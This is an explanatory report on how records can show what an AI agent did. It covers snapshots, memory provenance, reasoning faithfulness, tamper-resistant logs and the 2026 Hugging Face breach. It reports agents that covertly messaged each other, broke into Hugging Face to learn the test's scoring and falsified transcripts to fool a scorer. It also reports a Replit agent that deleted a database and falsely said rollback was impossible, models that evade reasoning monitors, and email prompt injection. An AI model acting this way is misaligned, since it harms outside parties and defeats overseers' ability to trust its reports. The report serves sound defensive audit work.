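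The final output of a run never goes back to the model, so if a harness changes it, the only outside evidence is the exit code, which doesn't show what the program printed. One of the two alterations missed with the third model changed a final test result, which the comparison had exempted, from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The comparison also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes, so someone who knew this could hide a false entry there.

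The tests covered fourteen coding tasks, each limited to seven minutes, and one team ran all of them. They don't show how well the method would work for an agent that runs for months and carries its memory from one session to the next. For a payment agent, the ledger also can't show what the bank did with the money, because that happens outside the sandbox.

### Invoice 123 and the bank's record

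The bank can serve as the second writer for payments. It records each transfer for its own purposes, and the agent can't edit its books. To reconcile the two records, the firm looks for each payment in the harness's log among the bank's transfers, which tests whether the payment happened. It then looks for each of the agent's transfers in the log, which tests whether the log is complete. The table shows four hypothetical results.

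| Bank's record | Harness's log | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to NEW-7731 on 4 March | The same | The payment happened as logged |
| €4,800 to NEW-7731 on 4 March | €4,800 to the supplier's old account | The log is wrong, or something changed the instruction on its way to the bank |
| €4,800 to NEW-7731 on 4 March and €900 to NEW-7731 on 6 March | Only the payment on 4 March | The log is incomplete, or someone else used the same bank login |
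| No transfer | A successful payment on 4 March | The log is false, or the payment went through another bank |

Suppose the two records agree that €4,800 went to NEW-7731. The firm can then ask the supplier whether that account is theirs. If it is, the supplier's bookkeeper has probably missed the payment. If it isn't, the firm still has to find out whether a fraudster wrote the email or a genuine email contained the wrong number.

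Whether the agent followed the policy depends on the approval record. If the manager approved the payment to the old account and the complete record contains no other approval, the transfer to NEW-7731 broke the policy and contradicts the firm's claim about March. If the manager explicitly approved NEW-7731, the agent complied, even if the account belongs to a fraudster. If the approval form asked for an account number but the system didn't keep it, whether the agent complied can't be determined.

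To support the claim for the whole of March, the firm would have to match every transfer, which is easier if it prepares in advance. The agent needs its own bank login so that nobody confuses its payments with an employee's. Each payment needs a reference number that appears in both records, because the bank may book a transfer a day later or combine several into one debit. The supplier should receive the records directly from the bank, since the firm could edit a statement before passing it on.

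The bank's record covers only payments that go through that bank. The firm would also need records for any company card or account elsewhere that the agent could have used, or evidence that the agent had no access to other means of payment. The bank's record also doesn't include the note of 2 March or its replacement on 10 March. To check those log entries, the firm would need a second writer alongside the harness.

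## Can records show what the agent knew and why it acted?

Records can show what text the model received before it paid invoice 123, if the harness stored that text at the time. They are much weaker evidence of why the model decided to pay. The model's own explanations are unreliable, so a better test is to rerun the decision with one part of the input changed.

### What a context snapshot contains

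A context snapshot is a stored copy or fingerprint of everything the harness gave the model before one decision. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count the task instructions, the harness's configuration and any system prompt among an agent's inputs. These inputs can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards because some come from the harness and some from the model's provider.

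The best time to take the snapshot is just before the harness calls the model, because only then does the whole request exist in one place. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends hashing the request at that point and storing a full copy. For the payment, the snapshot's index might look like this (the values are invented):

```
{
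  "request":       "sha256:e27a...",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:91be...",
  "memories":      [{"id": "note-417", "version": 1,
                     "source": "email-8812",
                     "hash": "sha256:4d0c..."}],
  "tool_results":  [{"tool": "get_invoice", "call": 2,
                     "hash": "sha256:b6f3..."}],
  "tool_list":     "sha256:08aa...",
  "model":         "example-model-2026-02",
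  "settings":      {"temperature": 0.7}
}
```

The first hash covers the exact request, including the order of its parts. The other hashes identify the parts, which the harness stores separately. The harness then hashes the index and adds that hash to the payment receipt, so the receipt's signature also covers the snapshot.

The context grows with each call to the model, so the receipt has to identify the snapshot for the call that produced the payment request. A snapshot from the start of the task wouldn't include the invoice.

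*Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar field for each action. This field holds hashes of the sources the agent retrieved, references to earlier tool outputs, and a label for the environment, such as testing or production. A separate field identifies the versions of the agent's code and tools.

Full snapshots take up space, and much of their content repeats. If storage is limited, Darinor suggests hashing everything but keeping full copies only of what would be hard to reconstruct, especially search results and memories. The provider's copy is a poor substitute, since OpenAI keeps nothing under some customers' terms. Darinor says OpenAI otherwise keeps API data for 30 days by default, so a copy from 4 March would be gone by early April.

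Snapshots can also contain other suppliers' data. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so the firm could give an auditor the key for the invoice payment without exposing the rest of the log.

### Tracing the payment back to the email

With a snapshot, the firm can recover the overwritten note on 20 March and find out where it came from:

1. The receipt for invoice 123 contains the hash of the snapshot's index. The firm retrieves the index and checks that it matches.
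2. The index lists version 1 of note 417. The stored text names account NEW-7731 and matches its hash.
3. The memory-write record for that version names email 8812 as the source and gives the email's hash.
4. The firm retrieves the email, checks its hash, and examines the sender's address and the full text.

In the earlier example, the note left out the email's promise that the finance director would confirm the change by phone. The firm knows from the snapshot that the input that led to the payment request contained the new account but not the promised call. It can therefore rule out that the model read the promise on 4 March and ignored it. Without the snapshot, the firm would know only that the email had once passed through the system.

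An agent's notes often lose the conditions attached to a claim. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which merging memories kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

The third step works only if the harness recorded the source when it saved the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the memory, the supporting evidence and how the system transformed it. It also recommends that memory systems distinguish raw observations, extracted facts and inferences. "The email names account NEW-7731" is an extracted fact, while "the supplier now uses NEW-7731" is an inference. If the harness didn't record the source, an auditor can inspect only the memory's current value, according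 to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026).

The firm also has to keep the source itself. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping any part of a session's history that fed into a memory for as long as the memory exists. In the invoice case that wouldn't be long enough, because the note disappeared on 10 March, ten days before the complaint.

An attacker may try to fake the source by adding a line such as "Source: verified supplier database" to the email, which a poorly designed harness might copy into the memory record. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness can prevent this by labeling each tool result according to the call that produced it and ignoring labels inside the text.

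*MemLineage* (2026) adds signatures to memory entries, with keys for the user, the agent and any other permitted writer. The signatures would show whose key signed the note, but not whether the email behind it was genuine.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much such links between pieces of text help. They built a harness add-on that records what moves between the environment, the context and memory, and ran it on 240 multi-step tasks. They planted faults in half the runs, such as a false source label or a memory that had lost its restrictions. In 98.3% of the faulty runs, working backwards through the full records identified the exact step where the fault began. This fell to 48.3% without the links and to 16.7% with only a log of tool calls.

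The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so results from real incidents would probably be worse. Recording added little overhead, though. Most records took 12–22 microseconds to write, and they averaged 524 bytes, not counting the stored text.

### What a snapshot leaves out

The snapshot shows that the note was in the model's input, but not that the model relied on it. The same account number might have appeared on the invoice, for example, and the model might have copied it from there.

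The harness could also store one request and send the model a different one. A copy from a proxy or the model's provider would show the difference. Dai and colleagues used such copies to check their ledger.

Even an exact copy of the request can omit something that affected the decision. Servers that run models often save time by keeping intermediate calculations for text they have already processed, in what is called the KV cache. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested cases where an agent abandons a line of work and deletes it from the conversation, but the server keeps the cache. It compared pairs of requests with identical text, one using the old cache and one using a fresh cache. The old cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the cache fixed the problem in all 25.

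Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in sessions where the server keeps its state between turns. They propose recording an identifier for the cache, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal one.

### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose the harness had stored this on 4 March: "The supplier has changed banks. I'll use the new account from memory." A signature on that text wouldn't show that this reasoning led the model to pay.

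Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they plant a hint in the prompt and, if the model uses it, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of twelve open-weight models by Young, which found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

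Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the test most relevant to the invoice case in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each of 5,000 samples also contained a clue to the user's preferences, drawn from material such as emails or personal notes. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

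When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the clue to the preference came from a tool, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

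A payment agent gets most of its information through tools and memory, so its reasoning may be least informative about its most important inputs. But the experiment concerned opinions, not payments, and a language model judged the reasoning. A second judge found the same pattern but higher disclosure rates for every model.

Telling the models to name the source of everything they used didn't reliably help. The gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In some cases it narrowed only because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

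The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect which answers had followed a preference. It scored 0.71–0.73, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer added 0.01–0.02 to the score when the clue came from the user. For clues from tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) compares four commercial models' explanations of their decisions with the factors that changed those decisions. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system and explained each choice in a few sentences. Tafveez then changed one factor, ran the case again and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the change. The table gives the range of results across the models.

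| Change to the case | Decisions that changed | New explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| No cost for inspecting the evidence | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| A more severe possible problem | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A possible named report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| A problem more likely (70%) | 9–66% | 92–97% for Sonnet 4.6 |

The third row is the most worrying for an auditor, because presentation often changed the decision without appearing in the explanation. The reverse happened with probability, where Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned the higher risk but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. These rates don't apply to decisions in general, because Tafveez chose cases that each change might affect. The third row also covers only 25 cases per model.

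Written reasoning is more reliable in some settings. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested causation directly in two models on artificial tasks, by replacing the content of single reasoning steps and checking whether the final answer changed as predicted. The more capable model's answers depended more consistently on its stated steps, while the weaker model's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder.

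In ordinary use, a model's reasoning can omit an influence that nobody planted. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, planned an alternative history involving Woodrow Wilson. In 27 of 30 attempts, its reasoning didn't mention how it would portray him. In the other three, it described him as neutral, although the prompt said the opposite.

Future models may also leave less readable reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though it bases this largely on tests in which the model was told to try. Astra's "looped" design reuses the same layers of the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that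 several safety experts fear other companies will extend this design until people can't read the reasoning at all.

Agent Flight Recorder leaves chains of thought out of its records because they vary between models and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and contracts may forbid logging them. Darinor recommends storing them where the provider makes them available. They are probably worth keeping as leads for a firm in a payment dispute. If the reasoning mentions a confirmed phone call, for example, the firm knows to look for a record of the call.

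### Asking the agent afterwards

If the firm asks the agent on 20 March why it paid NEW-7731, the model generates a new answer from its current context. By then the memory store contains only the 10 March note, and the model has no record of its earlier calculations unless the harness supplies one. Its explanation is a guess based on whatever records it has, though it may sound like a recollection.

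An incident from July 2025 shows how to check such an account. The investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes. The agent said it had panicked when the database appeared empty, and that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

The claim about the rollback could be tested, and it was false. Logs could also have shown whether the database had returned empty results before the deletion. No log could show that the agent had "panicked", or that anything like panic caused the deletion. Agent Flight Recorder uses a similar deletion as a design example and lists what an investigation must determine: which tool call ran, which safety rule checked it, and whether a person approved it. An investigator can establish all three without asking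 the agent.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes asking an agent to explain a suspicious action as soon as a monitoring program detects it. The system signs the explanation and compares it with signed records of what the agent did. Asking immediately gives the agent less time to lose or replace the relevant context.

The firm can make an explanation more useful by splitting it into separate claims. For example, the agent might say, "I paid the new account because the supplier had confirmed it by phone." The snapshot shows whether the model had received any confirmation, and phone records may show whether the call took place. Even if both happened, the firm still needs to test whether the confirmation was the reason the agent paid.

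### Playing back a run or computing it again

Engineers use "replay" to mean two things. In the first, the harness runs again but receives the stored model replies and tool results instead of making new calls. In the invoice case, this could show whether the harness correctly turned the model's reply into a bank instruction. It can't show whether the model would make the same decision again, because the model doesn't run.

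The second is to send the stored context to the model again and get a new reply. This tests the decision, but the harness must not be able to reach the real bank. If the new reply differs from the original, the recorded tool results may no longer fit, and someone has to simulate the rest of the run.

The same input can produce different replies for several reasons. Models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a score z for each possible next token. The software then usually picks a token at random, with the probabilities

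pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At a temperature of zero, the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change the result. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions matters. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. This usually changes the token scores very slightly, but that is enough to reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and everything after that token can differ.

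Deterministic inference avoids this by doing calculations in the same order, however many other requests the server is handling. The software also fixes the *seed*, the starting point for any random choices. The same request should then give the same reply on the same model, software and hardware, though replies usually take longer.

A mismatch then suggests that the records are wrong or that something outside them affected the original run. A match confirms that the recorded input leads to the recorded payment request, but it doesn't identify which part of the input mattered.

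Without deterministic inference, a single rerun is weak evidence. If the model paid on 4 March but asks for confirmation when rerun, the difference may be due to chance. The firm has to run the request many times and count how often each result occurs.

### Checking which model produced the reply

The harness records the model name in the snapshot, and that name may not match the model that ran. The provider may have used another version, or the harness may have logged the wrong name. If the provider signs the reply together with the model's name, the harness can't change either one without detection, but the firm still has to trust the provider to name the right model.

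An auditor can do more if the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available. The auditor hashes the weights to confirm the version, gives the model the recorded context, and calculates how likely it was to write each token of the recorded reply. At a temperature of zero, nearly every token should be the model's first choice. At higher temperatures, the auditor adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

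L = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | context, earlier tokens)

If L is far below what the model normally gives its own replies, another model probably wrote this one.

The test works best on long replies. A payment request contains little besides the tool's name, an invoice number and an account number copied from the context. Many models would therefore write the same request. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it if only the provider has them.

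### Rerunning the decision with one memory changed

To test whether a note influenced the payment, the firm can rerun the stored request many times, both with and without the note. The difference in how often the agent pays estimates the note's effect. Tafveez's experiment uses the same logic, and Always-On Agents describes a tool that lets users edit an agent's memory and see how its behaviour changes.

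In the invoice case, simply removing the note would be a poor test of why the agent didn't check the account first. If NEW-7731 appears nowhere else in the context, the model can't pay that account without the note. The result would only show where the number came from, which is already clear from the snapshot.

A better test is to restore the missing sentence about the finance director's call. Suppose the agent pays without asking anyone in 46 of 50 runs (92%) with the original note, and in 9 of 50 (18%) with the restored one. The difference is 74 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is clearly not due to chance. The firm would have good evidence that losing that sentence contributed to the payment, and it could change how the harness writes notes.

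The firm could also test other explanations by labelling the note "from an unverified email" or removing an instruction to pay invoices on the day they fall due. But it could miss a cause if it changed only one item at a time. If the invoice and the note both contained the new account, removing either might make no difference, because the agent needed only one of them. The firm would have to remove both to see the effect.

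Reruns show how the model tends to respond to a given input. If the agent pays in 46 of 50 runs, the four exceptions mean the firm still can't be sure what led to the decision on 4 March. The firm also needs the same version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn it, the firm can still read the snapshot but can only test how a different model would have responded.

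## What could investigators establish in the Hugging Face incident?

Investigators could establish that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and roughly the order of events, because records from both companies agreed. They also had the agents' written reasoning. But they couldn't show that their records were complete, and the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

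OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a given vulnerability. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find ways to cheat on the test. They broke into its production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

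### The evidence and how OpenAI supplied it

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sources:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning
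- a copy of the main message board, with over 70,000 messages and files

The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could also remove non-public information from their report.

The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to identify their writers. They succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and could identify the writers of only a quarter.

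OpenAI used a simpler method for the third visit, in mid-August. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators did not learn until then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts.

When they repeated the test on the larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely writer of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share contained in the transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The test also doesn't cover any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

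Some of the missing activity was lost in resets, which returned an agent's working environment to an earlier state. A reset erased recent entries from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages it didn't remember sending.

### Rebuilding the times of actions

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If the agent saw time t₁ at step n₁ and time t₂ at step n₂, the estimate for step n is

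t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120. Spacing the steps evenly puts step 105 at 14:02:30. If step 101 was a command that ran for nine minutes, this estimate is more than six minutes too early.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test understates the method's errors, because known times tend to cluster and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI also retrieved the correct times of 20 actions, and the investigators' times for these were at most a few minutes off.

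The event table in OpenAI's technical report allows a further check, though some of its times may come from the same transcripts. All times are in UTC.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials on the board | About 09:40 on 10 July | 09:41 on 10 July |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | About 04:40 on 11 July | 04:38 on 11 July |
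| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | About 16:00 on 11 July | 16:07 on 11 July |
| The main message board starts | 23:00 on 8 July | 16:01 on 8 July |

The seven-hour difference in the last row probably comes from different definitions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the board had learned to create entries about seven hours before it posted its first message. The reports also disagree about the first event, where the investigators mention two working credentials and OpenAI lists 14.

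### What Hugging Face's records added

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The commentator Dubach reports that the first action the company recovered dates from 02:28 on 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems, so it seems to have recovered records from outside those systems too.

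These include a command on an outside sandbox at 04:01 that day. OpenAI dates the first command on what appears to be the same sandbox to 08:30. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, and OpenAI doesn't explain it in its report.

The two companies' records also contained matching details. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. Its records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches are the best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because they don't depend on either company's records alone.

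### Established, estimated or taken on trust

| Finding | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Established | Matching details in both companies' records |
| Agents worked together through the message board | Established | The messages, which investigators could match to transcripts |
| Some transcripts contain false entries | Established | At least 96 transcripts with clear evidence |
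| About 700 agents joined the attack | Estimated | A language model's classification of the transcripts |
| Most attackers wanted information about the scoring | Estimated | A language model's reading of 100 agents' reasoning |
| Nobody changed the message board before OpenAI copied it | Judged likely | The investigators saw only failed attempts |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's word | The investigators noticed no redactions |
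| Nothing critical is missing from 26 June to 6 July | OpenAI's word | The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July |
| The main model was for research and not for release | OpenAI's word | The investigators couldn't run the model |

The gap before 6 July might have been avoidable. OpenAI told the investigators that it had switched to a new package server that day, which erased the earlier messages. OpenAI also wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. If that storage still contains the earlier message board, investigators could check whether anything important happened there.

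The agents' motives are also uncertain. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In their sample of 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in the scoring and 89 expressed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may omit what influenced its actions.

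Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis because reading over a thousand very long transcripts by hand would have taken far too long. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the agents, but they aren't confident that they would have caught it.

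### Did false entries reach OpenAI's monitors?

The false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such scorer.

Wijk and colleagues also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They acknowledge that a successful enough attempt might leave no trace, but argue that if such attempts had occurred, they would expect to see some moderately sophisticated ones too. Their search missed some of the simple tests, so the true share of falsified transcripts is probably somewhat above 7%.

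OpenAI wrote in its report that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". A critic of the investigation says this has been proven false, because the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

The two reports appear to conflict. Wijk and colleagues guess that if OpenAI had used a scorer, the scorer would have read transcripts like theirs. If OpenAI's monitors also read such transcripts, the false entries reached them. But OpenAI doesn't say which logs its monitors use, and they may use different ones. OpenAI may also have meant only that agents failed to change existing entries, and the investigators found no successful case of that either.

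"Proven false" is therefore too strong, but OpenAI should explain the discrepancy. It had reviewed a draft containing the investigators' findings before both reports came out on 26 August. It could settle the matter by identifying the logs its monitors read and comparing them with the 96 transcripts.

### Were these logs or an audit trail?

The same critic argues that the investigators had only logs, which showed what had probably happened, whereas an audit trail would have let them verify it. This is largely right, because the transcripts had gaps and lacked times for individual actions, the agents could influence what went into them, and OpenAI kept and selected them. They don't meet the payment-card industry's standard of being independently verifiable.

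Hugging Face's records independently confirm parts of the attack, and the test with random messages gives a measure of how much is missing, so the critic goes too far in claiming that nobody can verify any of this. The critic also mentions only one check on the reconstructed timestamps, the 20 timestamps that OpenAI supplied, and leaves out the test with 139,000 cases.

The critic exaggerates what message signatures achieved in claiming that they gave the agents better ways to check the truth than the people running them had. Some agents began signing only on 13 July, when the attack was nearly over, and they signed 429 of about 63,000 messages. Nothing outside the board confirmed who held each key, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

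### Which gaps could better records have closed?

The table compares three measures: signing each transcript entry outside the agent's control, sending regular timestamps or checkpoints to an outsider, and having a second writer record the same events.

| Gap | Signed entries | Outside timestamps or checkpoints | Second writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Closed, if the signer's clock is right | Partly, by giving a latest possible time | Closed, if its clock is right |
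| Activity lost in resets | Not closed | Could reveal the loss but not restore the entries | Closed, if its copy survived the reset |
| Possible changes to the message board | Not closed, because the board is a separate record | Would reveal changes to messages already covered | Closed, if it also copied the board |
| False results in transcripts | Not closed if the signer received the false result | Not closed | Closed, if it saw the real result |
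| OpenAI's selection of transcripts | Not closed | Partly, if the checkpoints included the total number of runs | Closed only if an outsider kept the full record |
| The agents' motives | Not closed | Not closed | Not closed |

A checkpoint of the message board would have been especially useful. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but its event table shows that agents had gained administrator access to the server by 13 July. The agents may have had a week to change or delete messages. If an outsider had stored a checkpoint on the evening of 12 July, the investigators could have checked whether the messages from the main days of the attack had changed since then.

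A second recorder would have helped only if the agents couldn't reach it. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. They might have been able to tamper with a recorder inside that machine. A recorder elsewhere on the network would have been safer, but it might not have captured what ran inside the sandbox.

Agents communicated outside the main board too. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the package server in the relevant period, but the investigators didn't check this figure carefully. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories on that server that agents had used for messages, though some may date from after the attack. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and only a second writer covering that traffic could have recorded these exchanges.

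None of these measures would have made anyone act on the records sooner. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. Judging with hindsight, OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

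## What keeps a record trustworthy when the agent is compromised?

A record of a compromised agent's actions is trustworthy only to the extent that the attacker can't reach the program that writes it, the key that signs it, and the copies kept elsewhere. The attacker may be someone whose goals the agent serves, or the agent itself if it pursues unauthorized goals of its own. In either case, the agent can use all the access its harness has.

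The table lists five levels of control, from the weakest attacker to the strongest.

| The attacker controls | What fails | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's output | The agent's own account of what it did and why | Entries that other software makes from the actual tool calls |
| The agent's files and credentials | Integrity of any log the agent can edit, and the meaning of signatures made with keys it can read | A recorder and a signing key outside the agent's privileges |
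| The harness | Completeness and truth of the harness's log | A gateway outside the harness that records every consequential action before passing it on |
| The whole machine | Every entry from the break-in onwards, and earlier ones if the old keys still exist | Forward security for old entries, and a recorder on another machine for new ones |
| The operator | The whole record, including the operator's copies | Outside checkpoints at a stated interval, and records that other parties keep |

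### When the attacker controls only the model's output

Suppose the email of 2 March contained hidden instructions and the model followed them two days later. The harness still works as designed, so it correctly logs a payment of €4,800 to NEW-7731. The unreliable entries are those the model wrote itself, such as "supplier confirmed the change by phone". The harness should record facts from the tool calls and label the model's explanations as claims.

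Safety rules also belong outside the model. Muruaga (2026) argues in *Bounded Agents* that an approval rule in the prompt isn't equivalent to one enforced by separate software, because a model can ignore its prompt. Muruaga proposes software that checks each request against the agent's permissions, the declared task and the agent's earlier actions. For example, the software might let an agent read confidential documents or send external email, but not both in the same session.

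To test this, Muruaga assumed that the model was already compromised and inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to planted instructions, the success rate of attempts to send data out fell from 75–100% to zero. Checking requests against the declared task cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

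These checks don't cover every argument of every call. If the declared task is to pay suppliers, a payment to the wrong account may still look permissible, so the firm needs an accurate record of the calls that the checks allowed.

### When the attacker controls the agent's files and credentials

Many agents can run commands, and those commands can change any file the agent's user account can change, often including the log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. A 2026 preprint found that current coding agents can alter their own traces.

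Operating systems have long protected logs by having a separate account own them and preventing ordinary programs from writing to them. Linux can also mark a log file as append-only. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends the same for agents, with write access only for the runtime, the software that runs the agent. This works only if the agent's tools run under a different account from the runtime, because tools that share its account can also write to the log.

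*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls in NIST's security catalogue, one on separating duties and one on protecting audit information from unauthorized changes and deletion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre also calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

The signing key needs the same isolation. In Gupta's design, a wrapper around the agent's tools hashes the arguments of each call, forwards the call and hashes the result. It sends both hashes to a separate service, which signs the receipt with a key that only the service holds. The service rejects calls to undeclared tools and calls that bypass the wrapper.

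This stops an attacker from copying the key, but not necessarily from misusing it. If the attacker takes over the wrapper, the service will sign whatever hashes the wrapper submits. It is safer for the program that holds the key to make the call itself.

Gupta reports that the full system, including programs that monitor the receipts, slowed agents by less than 6.5% on average over 150 test runs. The other results are hard to use because the paper's text and tables disagree. According to the text, the system cut detection time by 12.4% compared with ordinary log monitoring, but the table shows a drop from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, which is 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table. The signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of events in 85% of runs, but the paper doesn't explain what went wrong in the rest.

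Other credentials matter as much as the signing key. If the agent knows the bank password, it can pay someone without going through the program that records payments. The firm should give the password only to that program.

### The reference monitor

The requirement that an agent can't bypass its recorder has a precedent in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which examined computers that US Air Force staff with different security clearances would share. The main concern was a malicious user who didn't need to break in because they had a legitimate account, and a compromised agent is in a similar position.

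The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the checks can remove them.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that skips the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same protection and testing.
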